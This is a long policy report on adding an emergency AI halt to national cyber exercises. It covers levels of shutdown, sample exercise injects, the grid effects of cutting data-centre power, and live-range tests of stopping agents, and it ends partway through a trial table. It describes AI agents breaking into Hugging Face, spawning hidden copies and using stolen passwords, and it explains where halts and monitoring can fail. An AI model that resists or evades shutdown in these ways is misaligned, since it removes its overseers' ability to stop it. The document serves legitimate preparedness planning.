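# Scripting an emergency AI halt into a national cyber exercise

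## What an emergency AI halt is, and how a national cyber exercise is scripted

An emergency AI halt means quickly stopping or restricting an AI system because of danger. A government may order the halt, or the company running the system may decide on it alone. It can range from slowing a service down to switching off the machines. In a national cyber exercise, ministries, utilities, companies and armed forces rehearse their response to an invented attack on computer networks. The best known include Cyber Storm in the United States, the North American power industry's GridEx, and Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia runs.

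Emergency AI halts became an active policy issue in 2026. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes three bills that members of the US Congress introduced between late July and late September, including an AI Kill Switch Act meant to force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. Ministers, regulators, AI companies and the firms that rent them computers would have to coordinate on such an order, perhaps within hours. Cyber exercises are designed to practise this kind of coordination.

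### How a large AI model reaches its users

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, and inference is running the trained model. For the most capable models, both happen in data centres full of specialised chips. Users send requests to a data centre and receive replies computed there, but they never receive the weights. The provider keeps the same weights loaded on many machines, often in several regions, so unplugging one machine would not stop the model.

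Customers can get access to such a hosted model from its developer, through an app or an interface that other companies' software can call, or from a cloud company that resells it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing controls around inference, covers Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell their own models, and Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which also carry other developers' models. It treats Microsoft's Azure OpenAI as OpenAI's product inside Microsoft's own access controls. A hospital that uses Anthropic's Claude through Google has its account with Google and pays Google. If Anthropic shut off only the access it sells directly, the hospital might be unaffected until Google acted too.

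The survey also includes details that would matter for gathering evidence quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though some customers opt for no retention, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Amazon can route one customer's requests across several regions, so the servers that process a request may be in a different jurisdiction from the person who sent it.

An emergency AI halt will often have to stop an agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines what actions it can take. The harness may run on the customer's computers while the model runs in the data centre, so a halt could be applied in either place.

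Copies outside the provider's control are harder to shut down. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that nearly all current AI runs in third-party data centres, where an operator can cut it off, but that shutting down a copy on someone's own device requires remote access to the device and a user who has not tampered with it. Speaking of AI spread across phones, laptops and networks, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the provider cannot recall them afterwards.

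### The degrees of a halt

For a hosted model, a halt can stop at any of six steps, which run roughly from narrow to wide.

1. Blocking accounts. The provider cuts off the customers it suspects. Some products work on a finer scale: according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and one tool also blocks the credentials an agent needs to go on. Blocking fails when the culprit holds accounts that nobody has linked to him.
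2. Throttling. The provider lowers the number of requests, or the amount of text, that each customer may send per minute. Providers already set such limits for commercial reasons. A throttle slows an attack and buys time, and it slows everyone else it covers.
3. Disabling one capability. The model goes on answering but can no longer run code or browse the web, say, or a filter blocks replies on some subject. The filters are leaky. *Beyond Training* rated output filtering against twelve adversary cases and found it adequate in two, partial in five and inadequate in five.
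4. Stopping inference. The provider withdraws a model version or the whole service. Anthropic had to do this in 2026, when a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models. As Mondaq recounts, the company had no means of separating them from American users and disabled access for everyone.
5. Stopping training. The developer suspends the computation that is producing or improving a model. The public loses nothing that day, so a minister may find this easier to order than a stop to inference, although it may cost the company more.
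6. Cutting power. Someone shuts down the chips or the building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) judges this relatively straightforward so long as the AI is confined to data centres. Other tenants of the building would go dark as well. Axios recalls a finer instrument that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024: chips that will not run without a valid licence.

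The order is open to argument. *Beyond Training* has its own order, from rate limits to suspending a customer, retiring a model version and terminating the platform. Putting throttling lowest is right if it applies to one customer. Throttling all customers is a heavier measure than blocking four of them, so a script has to specify whether the minister is ordering a throttle on one customer or on all.

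It also has to make clear whether an order to stop inference covers the developer's own use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were running in internal tests, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Withdrawing a product from customers would not have stopped them.

Even the last step may not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind any off switch: someone can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. It separates stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Passwords that an agent has stolen and passed on remain compromised after the agent is off. Someone must also confirm that the stop worked. Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill" for this, in which an organisation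 tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. Much of this depends on who telephones whom and what they know at the time, and an exercise can test that without touching a real model.

### How an exercise is built

American planners follow a common doctrine, set out in the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The department's cyber defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses it for everything from two-hour seminars to multi-day international exercises.

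Planners start by setting objectives, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In the manual's example, the staff of "Central City" must put out a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing of a chemical spill. Planners choose the scenario, such as a rogue AI, only after setting the objectives, so that it gives players a chance to meet them. Up to five planning meetings follow, and from the final one onwards the planners should make no major changes to design or scope.

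The exercise planners' main product is the master scenario events list, a timed table of everything staff will feed to players and the responses they expect. Each item they feed to players, such as an alert, a call or a news report, is called an inject. Staff keep contingency injects in case players miss an expected step. If players act earlier than scripted, staff note the time and let play continue.

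The exercise control team runs all this. A lead controller manages the staff, a second person times the injects, and a "ground truth" adviser keeps the facts of the scenario consistent. Other staff, in a simulation cell, call and write to players in the role of absent organisations; CISA's *Controller Evaluator Handbook* (2024) gives media reporters and next of kin as examples. CISA's *Prepared Together Cyber Storm IX Recap* reports that about one hundred planners ran that exercise from the agency's headquarters. For an AI halt, the cell might have to play a foreign regulator or an AI developer that declined to take part.

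Evaluators observe the exercise without taking part. They use a guide that breaks each capability into a task, its size and a time limit, and compare what players did with what existing plans and procedures require. Players give their own views in a meeting straight after play, known as a hotwash. The evaluators' findings go into an after-action report, with an improvement plan that gives each correction an owner and a deadline. Some of these reports are public, including CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), which lists participants and summarizes the exercise's design.

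### A sample inject

Under DHS doctrine, each entry in the events list has ten fields. An entry for an AI halt, with invented companies and times, might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 14 |
| Scenario time | Day 2, 10:40 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Mode | Telephone, then the same text by email |
| From | Simulation cell, playing the duty security manager of Developer A, an AI company |
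| To | Duty officer, national cyber security agency |
| Message | "This is an exercise. I am the duty security manager at Developer A. At 09:55 we found agents running on our main model inside the network of a regional electricity company, using stolen passwords. We blocked the four accounts we could tie to them. The activity has continued from accounts we had not linked. We can throttle the model for all customers in ten minutes, or switch off its ability to run code within the hour. Is the government asking us to do either? Who is asking, and under what power? This is an exercise." |
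| Expected response | The duty officer logs the call, asks for the evidence, asks who else sells access to the model, alerts the officials who advise the minister, and tells the caller by 11:10 who will decide |
| Objective | Within 60 minutes of a first credible report that a hosted AI model is attacking essential services, put a written choice of halt measures before the person who can order one |
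| Notes | Cloud Company B resells the model under separate accounts: reveal this only if a player asks. If nobody has reached the minister's office by 11:25, release contingency inject 14A, a call from a journalist. Evaluators record the actual time of each call |

The opening and closing words follow PBCHERC's *MSEL Inject Form* (2015), a healthcare preparedness form whose scripted message about a storm-damaged emergency centre begins and ends the same way. They help prevent people from mistaking an exercise message for a real one. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and fighter aircraft took off in response. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. A stray message from an AI halt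 exercise could similarly lead a company to cut off its customers.

The note about Cloud Company B is the main test in this inject. A duty officer who does not know that cloud companies resell models will get the developer to throttle the model and think the matter is closed. Massachusetts has a blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* with separate boxes for expected and actual times. Planners should copy it, because delay is much of what an exercise like this would measure.

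In a distributed-play exercise, organisations respond from their own workplaces to a shared simulated crisis. In an executive tabletop, senior officials and chief executives say what they would decide as a scenario unfolds. In a live-fire exercise, such as Locked Shields, teams defend real computers on an isolated range against real attacks. The sample inject is written for distributed play, where the duty officer makes real calls but nobody throttles a real model.

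### Whether to use an existing exercise

A modest search found no public record of a national exercise that contained an AI halt. The search consisted of one web search and two news searches, all in English, up to 4 December 2026. It did not cover Cyber Storm X, which CISA had slated for autumn 2026, and could not have found a classified drill. The closest match was "AI Interrupted", a free three-hour online tabletop that GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* listed for 24 June 2026. It dealt with keeping an organisation running when its AI services are disrupted, but did not involve a government ordering the disruption. NATO's Cyber Coalition, which drew about 1,800 people from 34 countries in 2026, rehearsed attacks on power grids and satellites, and The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) found AI "oddly peripheral to the action".

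The case for adding a halt to an existing exercise is mostly practical. The planners, budget and guest list are already in place, and senior people attend. CISA's *Cyber Storm* page lists eight Cabinet-level departments, the White House and 60 companies at the 2010 edition. The organisations that a halt would disrupt often attend too. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that firms' workflows "could be disrupted overnight" if a model became unavailable, and an exercise with only AI companies and officials would leave out affected organisations such as power companies and hospitals.

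But a national exercise is crowded. Every sector brings its own objectives, and HSEEP planners should settle on a "reasonable number" of them, so the halt might be reduced to one phone call on the second afternoon. Planning is also slow. Cyber Storm has run on a two-year cycle, while three AI-control bills came before Congress in about two months, so the powers rehearsed could easily have changed since the first planning meeting.

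The exercise may also involve the wrong players. Ireland's team of more than 90 for Cyber Coalition drew on the Defence Forces, the National Cyber Security Centre, the health service and the electricity company ESB, with lawyers on hand. That team suits a power grid failure, but The Irish Times mentions no AI developer or cloud company among its members. This problem looks fixable. On 27 April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Fear of embarrassment may be harder to fix. Domestic Preparedness complains of elected officials and press staff so worried about "failing" an exercise that they refuse to take the system to its breaking point, and they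 could be embarrassed if a halt went wrong in front of 60 companies.

Under HSEEP, planners use discussions to develop new plans and real-time exercises to validate existing ones. If a country has not settled who may order a halt, on what evidence and through which companies, evaluators at a large exercise have nothing to compare the players' conduct with. A small tabletop with the AI developers, the cloud companies and the responsible minister should therefore come first and produce a written procedure, even a rough one. The national exercise can then test whether that procedure works when a power company has just lost its software. Planners who skip the tabletop would probably learn only that no procedure exists, which a morning's discussion could have shown them.

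## GridEx VIII: adding a halt to an exercise run by the power industry

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has run GridEx every two years since 2011 through its information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC. GridEx would suit an AI halt because the data centres that run large AI models draw so much electricity that switching them off suddenly disturbs the grid. A government planning a halt on that scale should at least warn the grid's operators first.

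### The November 2025 exercise

The distributed play of GridEx VIII ran on 18 and 19 November 2025. SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025) describes a plan in which a control cell near Washington, D.C. would send out injects in sequence, and players would work through their own procedures and simulate the reports and calls they would make. The premise was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. The objectives included coordinating with governments, suppliers and other industries, and finding weak points in backup communications.

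More than 370 organisations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025). Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70 percent. Part of the growth came from simpler ways to join. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes "GridEx-in-a-Box", a scaled-down package with two short scenarios, one physical and one cyber, and abbreviated events lists from which a utility picks the injects that suit it. The E-ISAC also offers a slide deck with facilitator's notes for utilities that only want a discussion. In the full exercise, organisations name their own planners, who can build local scenarios and injects around the E-ISAC's materials.

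An invitation-only executive tabletop followed on 20 November. According to APPA, its chief executive and a senior vice president attended, along with the heads of Nebraska Public Power District, Seattle City Light and the municipal utility in Roseville, California. Government executives also attended, but APPA does not name them.

It is unclear whether any AI developer, cloud operator or data-centre owner took part. Both APPA and *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* (Kovacs, 2025) list natural gas, water and telecommunications as the other sectors involved, and neither mentions an AI or data-centre company. One could have taken part as a supplier, but GridEx has struggled to attract suppliers before. The 2019 edition met six of its seven objectives and fell short on supply-chain participation, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NERC argues for greater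 coordination, review of emergency response plans nationwide*.

NERC published its lessons-learned report on 2 March 2026. According to APPA (2026), the report covers the scenario, participation figures, recommendations from both parts of the exercise and improvements planned for GridEx IX in 2027. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario involving a sporting event, drones and military threats. In one strand, drones targeted a transformer station and a switchyard at a nuclear power station.

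Utility Dive reports that participants in the drone strand found a "variety of guidance" from government agencies about which laws apply to drone detection and which technologies they may use. A NERC vice president said US aviation rules also deter utilities from acting against a drone until it is on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC's main recommendation on drones was for the US and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify lawful technology, and to clarify what support they can give. A utility told to disconnect a data centre because of a dangerous AI model would probably have similar questions about who has the power to order it. GridEx is good at exposing such gaps, but governments have to fix them.

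The 2023 tabletop's recommendations had already included better coordination between federal governments and industry in a large crisis and ways to keep voice and data communications working, according to Daily Energy Insider.

### What happens when data centres leave the grid

Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) cites a prediction that data centres' share of US electric load will triple, from 4 percent in 2024 to 12 percent. Power stations have to match their output to consumption continuously. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, generators produce too much, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, mostly near that customer.

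A sudden loss of data-centre load has already happened by accident. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic controls tried to restore it several times, causing six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data-centre load dropped off the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, says the event occurred in the zone of Dominion, the utility that serves most of Virginia.

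The data centres' own protective equipment, not the utilities', switched that load to backup power. At many sites this equipment counted voltage dips. It typically switched a site over after three dips in one minute, and the site stayed off the grid until someone reconnected it by hand, so about 1,260 MW did not return for hours. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability on this occasion, but grid operators had not anticipated the loss of load. They have historically planned for losing large power stations. Elsewhere NERC compares a sudden loss of data-centre load to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning.

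A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took out a line in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 MW then left the grid too. Total load on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, slightly less than the two groups' combined load. Operators cut generation and brought the balance back within limits in nine minutes, where the NERC standard allows 30.

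The most important detail for an AI halt is that these data centres kept working. Their batteries and diesel generators keep the computers running when the grid fails, so if a minister told a utility to cut a site's supply, an AI model there would probably keep running on diesel at first. The order also has to reach the people who control the building, who must then shut down the chips or the backup supply.

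The second wave in 2026 shows another risk. Shutting down a few sites could raise the voltage at neighbouring data centres that the order does not cover, and they might disconnect too. Exercise staff would need to give players enough information to tell these data centres apart from the sites under the order.

NERC has been working on large loads since the 2024 event, though mostly on accidental disconnections. In January 2026 NERC (2026) published a review of how crypto-mining facilities had similarly disconnected and reconnected. Slides from ESIG (2026), the Energy Systems Integration Group, show that many grid entities have no process for agreeing protection requirements with the companies that connect large loads. On 4 May NERC issued its Level 3 "Essential Actions" alert, urging seven steps, with replies due by 3 August. On 16 July, six days before the second Virginia event, the Federal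 Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to file a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026. PJM does not expect requirements for riding through disturbances until 2027.

Some of this work would be useful in an AI halt. NERC's 2024 review advises grid operators to write ramp rates, the speed at which a site may add load, into their agreements with large customers. The May alert asks planners to collect ramp rates for both adding and shedding load, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services. Savalia argues that data centres should have an orderly way to reconnect to the grid as well as better settings for when to disconnect. The agreements with large customers could also include an emergency ramp-down and telephone numbers for both control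 rooms.

### An abrupt cut and a staged ramp-down

Suppose a region uses 100,000 MW, and a government orders a halt at several AI campuses that together draw 3,000 MW, roughly the size of the first wave in July 2026. A halt to one model would probably reduce demand by far less, because the chips could switch to other work and even idle machines draw some power.

We assume that generators can lower their output by 400 MW a minute. This is plausible because PJM's recovery in July 2026 averaged about 420 MW a minute, although automatic responses and neighbouring grids may have contributed. We estimate the rise in frequency by scaling up the 2024 event, when a 1,500 MW drop in demand raised frequency by 0.047 hertz. This estimate is crude because the response varies with how many power stations are running.

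In an abrupt cut, the campuses drop all 3,000 MW of load at once. Generators reduce the surplus by 400 MW a minute, so clearing it takes 3,000 ÷ 400 = 7.5 minutes. In a staged ramp-down, the campuses drop 300 MW every three minutes, in ten steps, and generators absorb each step in 45 seconds.

| | Abrupt cut | Ten steps, three minutes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Largest surplus of generation | 3,000 MW | 300 MW |
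| Time to absorb each drop | 7.5 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Approximate peak frequency | 60.094 Hz | 60.009 Hz |
| Last AI machines off after | 0 minutes | 27 minutes |
| AI computing still done after the order | None | Equal to 13.5 minutes at full power |

The grid would probably survive the abrupt cut on an ordinary day, since PJM lost about 3,800 MW without serious harm. But if neighbouring data centres reacted as they did then, another 1,100 MW or so would drop off the grid, and restoring the balance would take about ten minutes. Savalia points out that power stations already running at minimum output cannot go any lower, and they are more likely to be at minimum on a mild night than on a July morning. In a GridEx scenario, the attackers may also have damaged the grid already. Planners who want the choice to be hard should set the halt for a time when the grid is less able to absorb the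 cut.

In the staged version, agents that are stealing passwords or attacking a utility could do a lot of harm in 27 minutes, even on a shrinking number of machines. The data-centre operator could instead stop the dangerous model immediately, give its chips a harmless calculation to keep the power draw up, and then reduce that calculation on the grid operator's schedule. This is only a proposal, and it relies on the data-centre operator still controlling its own machines. If it cannot vouch for that, an immediate shutdown looks like the better choice, and the grid operator should get whatever warning is possible.

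### Where a halt would fit in GridEx

One short stream of injects would be enough to add a halt to distributed play. The stream below is invented and starts after a government has ordered the halt, so the power companies do not need to judge the evidence about the AI. The simulation cell plays the data-centre operator if no real one takes part.

| Scenario time | Recipient | Inject | What a good response includes |
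|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2, 13:00 | Grid operator's control room | A data-centre operator calls. It has orders to stop AI work at several campuses drawing 3,000 MW and can do so now or in steps. | Confirms that the order is genuine, agrees a schedule and warns the local utility |
| 13:12 | Local utility | A campus outside the order has moved to backup power after the voltage rose. | Lowers the voltage and reports the site separately from the halt |
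| 13:30 | Official reporting to the minister | One campus under the order is drawing nothing from the grid. | Asks whether its generators are running before reporting that the AI has stopped |
| 15:00 | Grid operator's control room | The data-centre operator says that the order is over and wants all 3,000 MW back in 15 minutes. | Checks that the government has lifted the order, then sets a ramp that available generation can meet |

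The 13:30 inject is the most likely to mislead players, because a meter reading of zero looks like success. Exercise control also has to supply the grid readings, since nobody will touch a real data centre. It should have two sets of frequency and voltage figures ready, one for an abrupt cut and one for a staged cut, and release the set that matches the players' choice.

In the executive tabletop, the executives need to decide only whether to give the grid operator the 27 minutes it wants while officials believe that agents running on the model are still attacking utilities. Utility chiefs can explain what the grid can withstand, but they are unlikely to know whether the chips can switch to harmless work or whether the developer's software stop has worked. If the only guests were the kinds APPA names, the executives would have to guess on both points.

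### What would have to change before GridEx IX

Planners would have to propose the halt well before the exercise. NERC scheduled planner registration for the November 2025 exercise to open in autumn 2024. On the same timetable, planning for GridEx IX would begin in autumn 2026, for an exercise in November 2027. The design would probably be fixed by the summer of 2027.

The guest list needs the most work. Utilities have a practical reason to attend. Graham notes that GridEx can help them meet NERC's requirement to test incident response plans at least every 15 months. Data centres had no comparable duty in mid-2026, since they were not on NERC's register of companies bound by its standards. That may change during the planning period, as Savalia reports that NERC must file criteria for registering computing loads by 1 March 2027. The draft would cover sites with as little as 20 MW of connected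 load. The organisers should invite data centres without waiting for that. They could start with DCFlex, a three-year project of the research institute EPRI on adjusting data centres' electricity use. Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility* puts its membership at 45. Google, Microsoft and Meta already work with utilities and grid operators there, and would be sensible first guests if they send the people who run their AI services as well as their energy staff.

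The planners would also need an objective for the halt. The 2025 objectives include responding to threats that could affect the grid's reliability, which covers a halt but is too general for evaluators to check. A better objective would be for the grid operator and the data-centre operator to agree a ramp-down schedule within ten minutes of a halt order. The scenario may need adjusting too, since GridEx VIII assumed an attack by a hostile state. The simplest change is to have that state's hackers use a commercial AI model. This would leave out the case of an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, but the grid operator's job is much the same in either case.

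After July 2026, NERC has good reason to rehearse a sudden loss of data-centre load, whatever the cause. If the planners write an inject for that, making a government order the cause would add little work. They could still leave the order out if they judge the legal position too unsettled or the two-day exercise too crowded. Then a utility that serves several large campuses could add the four injects to its own GridEx-in-a-Box session and invite the campus operators for an afternoon.

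## Cyber Storm and the NATO exercises: national play across sectors, and live ranges

GridEx is an exercise for the power industry, but an order to stop a widely used AI model would also affect hospitals, banks, supermarkets and government offices. The American exercise with the widest range of participants is Cyber Storm, which Congress has authorised as the National Cyber Exercise. Cyber Storm uses distributed play, while NATO countries hold live-fire exercises in Estonia on closed networks called cyber ranges. A halt calls for both kinds of practice, because officials have to get the order to the right people and someone then has to stop the software.

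### Cyber Storm IX: an attack through the cloud

CISA held the ninth Cyber Storm over three days in April 2024, with more than 2,200 participants. The after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), describes a fictional group, the NS9 Snakes, that used a hidden program called ADAMWare to control systems that companies rent from cloud providers. The group got in through customers' mistakes, such as careless software development and weak control over who could log in, without breaching the cloud providers. It then moved from system to system until it had full administrator rights.

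Food companies were the first affected in the Cyber Storm X scenario. According to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, a reprint of a CISA commentary, deliveries to shops slowed, payments failed at grocery chains, and news coverage of the delays confused the public. Exercise staff supplied the coverage through simulated news sites and social media.

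A halt script could borrow this plot. If the Snakes had run AI agents from a food company's hijacked account, the first account to block would have belonged to a victim, and blocking it might also have stopped that company's deliveries.

CISA's first finding concerned "shared responsibility", the usual division of security work in the cloud. The cloud company protects its data centres and the underlying systems, and the customer protects what it puts there, including its passwords and settings. Many customers were surprised by how little a cloud company can see of their data and programs during an incident. This affects the evidence for a halt. A cloud company can log and cut off requests to a model it hosts, but if a customer rents machines and loads an open-weight model onto them, the company may not know that an AI model is running.

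Staff from cloud companies sat in the simulation cell, ready to help customers investigate, but received "considerably fewer inquiries than anticipated". CISA explains that some organisations had not discovered the cloud attack by the end, and others had enough expertise of their own. A more worrying explanation is that many organisations buy cloud services through resellers and had no contact at the cloud company to call. Most participants had not read their service contracts closely before the exercise. Planners should therefore expect many duty officers to miss that the cloud company in the sample inject at the start of this report sells the same model under separate accounts.

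### Who played, and who was missing

The cloud companies on the participant list include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Rackspace. Intel is the only listed company known mainly for chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia are absent. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but the list does not show which of their staff took part. Employees who help customers with locked accounts may never have met the people who can withdraw a model.

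The rest of the list suits a halt scenario well. It includes the hospital group HCA Healthcare, more than a dozen banks, the National Security Council and the cyber agencies of Britain, Japan and Singapore. It also includes Dominion Energy, which took part three months before 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid in its part of Virginia. Planners would mostly need to add AI developers and a maker of AI chips. In 2024 CISA included 30 private organisations from food and agriculture, that year's featured sector, so it could presumably include five or six AI companies.

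CISA counted more than 200 participating organisations and 11 partner countries in its after-action report, but 300 organisations and nine partner countries in a recap a few weeks after the exercise. Anyone comparing the reach of a future AI edition with this one should therefore compare the lists of participants rather than the totals.

### What distributed play could test in a halt

In Cyber Storm IX, customers were supposed to call their cloud companies. In a halt, most calls go the other way, as companies warn customers that a service is about to disappear. Suppose a developer announces at 14:00 that it will withdraw a model at 15:00. The notice passes from the developer to a cloud company, then to a reseller, a hospital's IT desk and finally a ward. If each of the four handovers takes 25 minutes, the ward hears at 15:40, forty minutes after the model went offline. Distributed play is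 good at measuring such delays because the players use their real telephone numbers and contracts. The useful time to record is when the ward hears, since the developer's log would show only that it sent the notice.

In 2024, some organisations discovered that their main communication channel did not work during the incident and that they had no backup on record. An AI halt could cause the same problem if a company has built the model into its help desk or messaging.

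Warnings also have to cross borders. In 2024, partner countries shared enough information to know that the others were under attack, but they often withheld technical details they considered too sensitive. CISA itself was unsure which of its offices should be the main contact for foreign governments. If Washington ordered a halt to a model used in Singapore's hospitals, officials in Singapore would need a single American contact and enough detail to judge whether to stop other copies. An inject from a foreign agency, requiring a reply from an authorized official within 30 minutes, would test whether CISA now has a clear contact.

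The exercise tested top-level decisions less well. A joint cell scored the simulated attack "High", the orange level on the federal scale, without input from some key agencies, which lacked the people to contribute. CISA staff then briefed the Cyber Response Group, a National Security Council forum, which thought an attack of this size should realistically count as "Severe", the red level. The Cyber Response Group also recommended setting up a Unified Coordination Group to lead the federal response, but time ran out before players could see that group fully at work.

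Officials would start discussing a halt at this stage. Planners who want a halt decision within three days cannot wait for players to go through every level of escalation. They could start day 2 with the coordination group already in session, which is less realistic but gets the right people talking about the AI model. Or senior officials could make the decision in a tabletop beforehand, and exercise control could release it to the players as an order.

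The legal basis for a halt is another obstacle. CISA confined Cyber Storm IX to rules then in effect, and left out the incident-reporting rules under a 2022 act because regulators had not finished writing them. By that rule, players could not use the powers in the AI Kill Switch Act unless Congress had passed it. Planners could still script a voluntary request to the developer, or an order under an existing power, like the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off its models for everyone. Following current law would show senior officials how little they can order today, but it would leave any new power unrehearsed until after it takes effect.

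### What is public about Cyber Storm X

CISA scheduled Cyber Storm X, the tenth edition, for autumn 2026. In an August commentary, CISA section chief Jason Wells wrote that the exercise would involve 2,000 owners and operators of critical infrastructure "this fall". He listed "AI risks" among the threats to the country, alongside geopolitical activity and compromised edge devices, the equipment where a network meets the internet. He did not describe a scenario, so the commentary is not evidence that Cyber Storm X included an AI scenario, let alone a halt.

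News and web searches up to 4 December 2026 found no report that the exercise had taken place. This is weak evidence either way, because the 2024 after-action report came out in September, five months after play, and an exercise in November 2026 could easily have left little public trace by early December.

It is too late to influence Cyber Storm X, so the realistic target is the next edition, which would be in autumn 2028 on the usual two-year cycle. Planning for Cyber Storm IX took about 18 months. CISA held the concept meeting in December 2022, 16 months before play, presented the core scenario to planners eight months before play, and settled the events list four months before. On that timetable, AI companies should attend a concept meeting around the middle of 2027, and the halt should be in the scenario by early 2028.

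Cyber Storm has introduced new elements before. The 2010 edition gave a newly formed federal cyber centre its first operational test, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* web page, and between 2011 and 2014 the organisers replaced the single large event with 15 smaller exercises. An AI halt could also start in smaller exercises, with sessions for AI companies in 2027, and join the main event a year later.

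### Live ranges, and whether to allow AI on them

Locked Shields 2026 involved 41 nations and about 4,000 people. Teams defend the networks of a fictional country against attackers, and the organisers score them on how well they keep services running. Defenders who wrongly think they have removed an intruder quickly find out, because the intruder is a person who keeps attacking.

Cyber Coalition, the NATO exercise that Ireland joined in 2026, combines the two formats. About 200 exercise leaders worked in Tallinn, at the Estonian defence ministry's Cyber Range 14, while most of the 1,800 participants connected from their home countries. Teams defended digital versions of their own countries, instead of the imaginary ally used in earlier years, against a team of NATO hackers. A map showed each team's simulated power grid in green when it was up and in red when it was down. One of Ireland's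 two teams lost its grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering, and the other kept its grid up throughout.

"At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," Alan Sewell, a lead planner, told The Irish Times. The newspaper reports that security and ethical issues around "unleashing" AI made the planners hesitate, but it does not quote Sewell on these issues or explain them further. One possible worry is that an outside AI service would receive a good deal of information about the real infrastructure that national planners had modelled on the range. Another is that an agent might leave the range. Organisers have grounds to fear this, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been running in OpenAI's internal tests.

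In the same article, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, said that the time between an attacker finding a flaw and exploiting it could shrink from years to hours or even minutes. This is the argument against excluding AI, because teams that never face attackers working at that speed will be practising for slower attacks.

Other organisers have chosen differently. A month earlier, the NATO-accredited centre behind Locked Shields brought AI agents and Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber programme, into Crossed Swords, its exercise in Tallinn that trains people in offensive operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). The US National Guard's Cyber Shield, held in Arkansas in July, also incorporated AI (Ramírez-Rodríguez, 2026, *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense*).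 Agents can therefore be used on a range, at least by organisers who accept the risks. Cyber Coalition's planners have more reason for caution than either of these organisers if their range really does hold recognisable copies of 34 countries' systems. It would be better to run a halt test on a range that models an invented country.

### Testing a stop on a live range

In the test, exercise control starts AI agents on the range, the defenders order them to stop, and both sides write down what happened and when. Unlike in a real incident, exercise control has a complete record of how many agents it started, which passwords they hold and which computers they have reached, so it can check the defenders' claim that everything has stopped.

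Planners first have to decide what to use as the agents. They could write ordinary programs that imitate agents by logging in with stolen passwords and launching copies of themselves. These are safe and behave the same way every time, but they only do what their authors thought of. An open-weight model running on the range's own chips would behave less predictably and need no outside connection. Stopping it would test the defenders and the agents' software, but not a commercial provider's shutdown controls. Using a commercial model would test some of those controls, but it would require connecting the range to an outside network. The open-weight model looks like the best start, with a few imitation agents to ensure that the defenders face some difficult behavior.

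In this hypothetical trial, 40 agents use an open-weight model running on one server to attack a simulated electricity company. Other agents launched six of the 40, and those six are not on the defenders' list.

| Time | What the defenders see | What exercise control records |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 34 agents on the list. They send the stop instruction. | 40 agents running |
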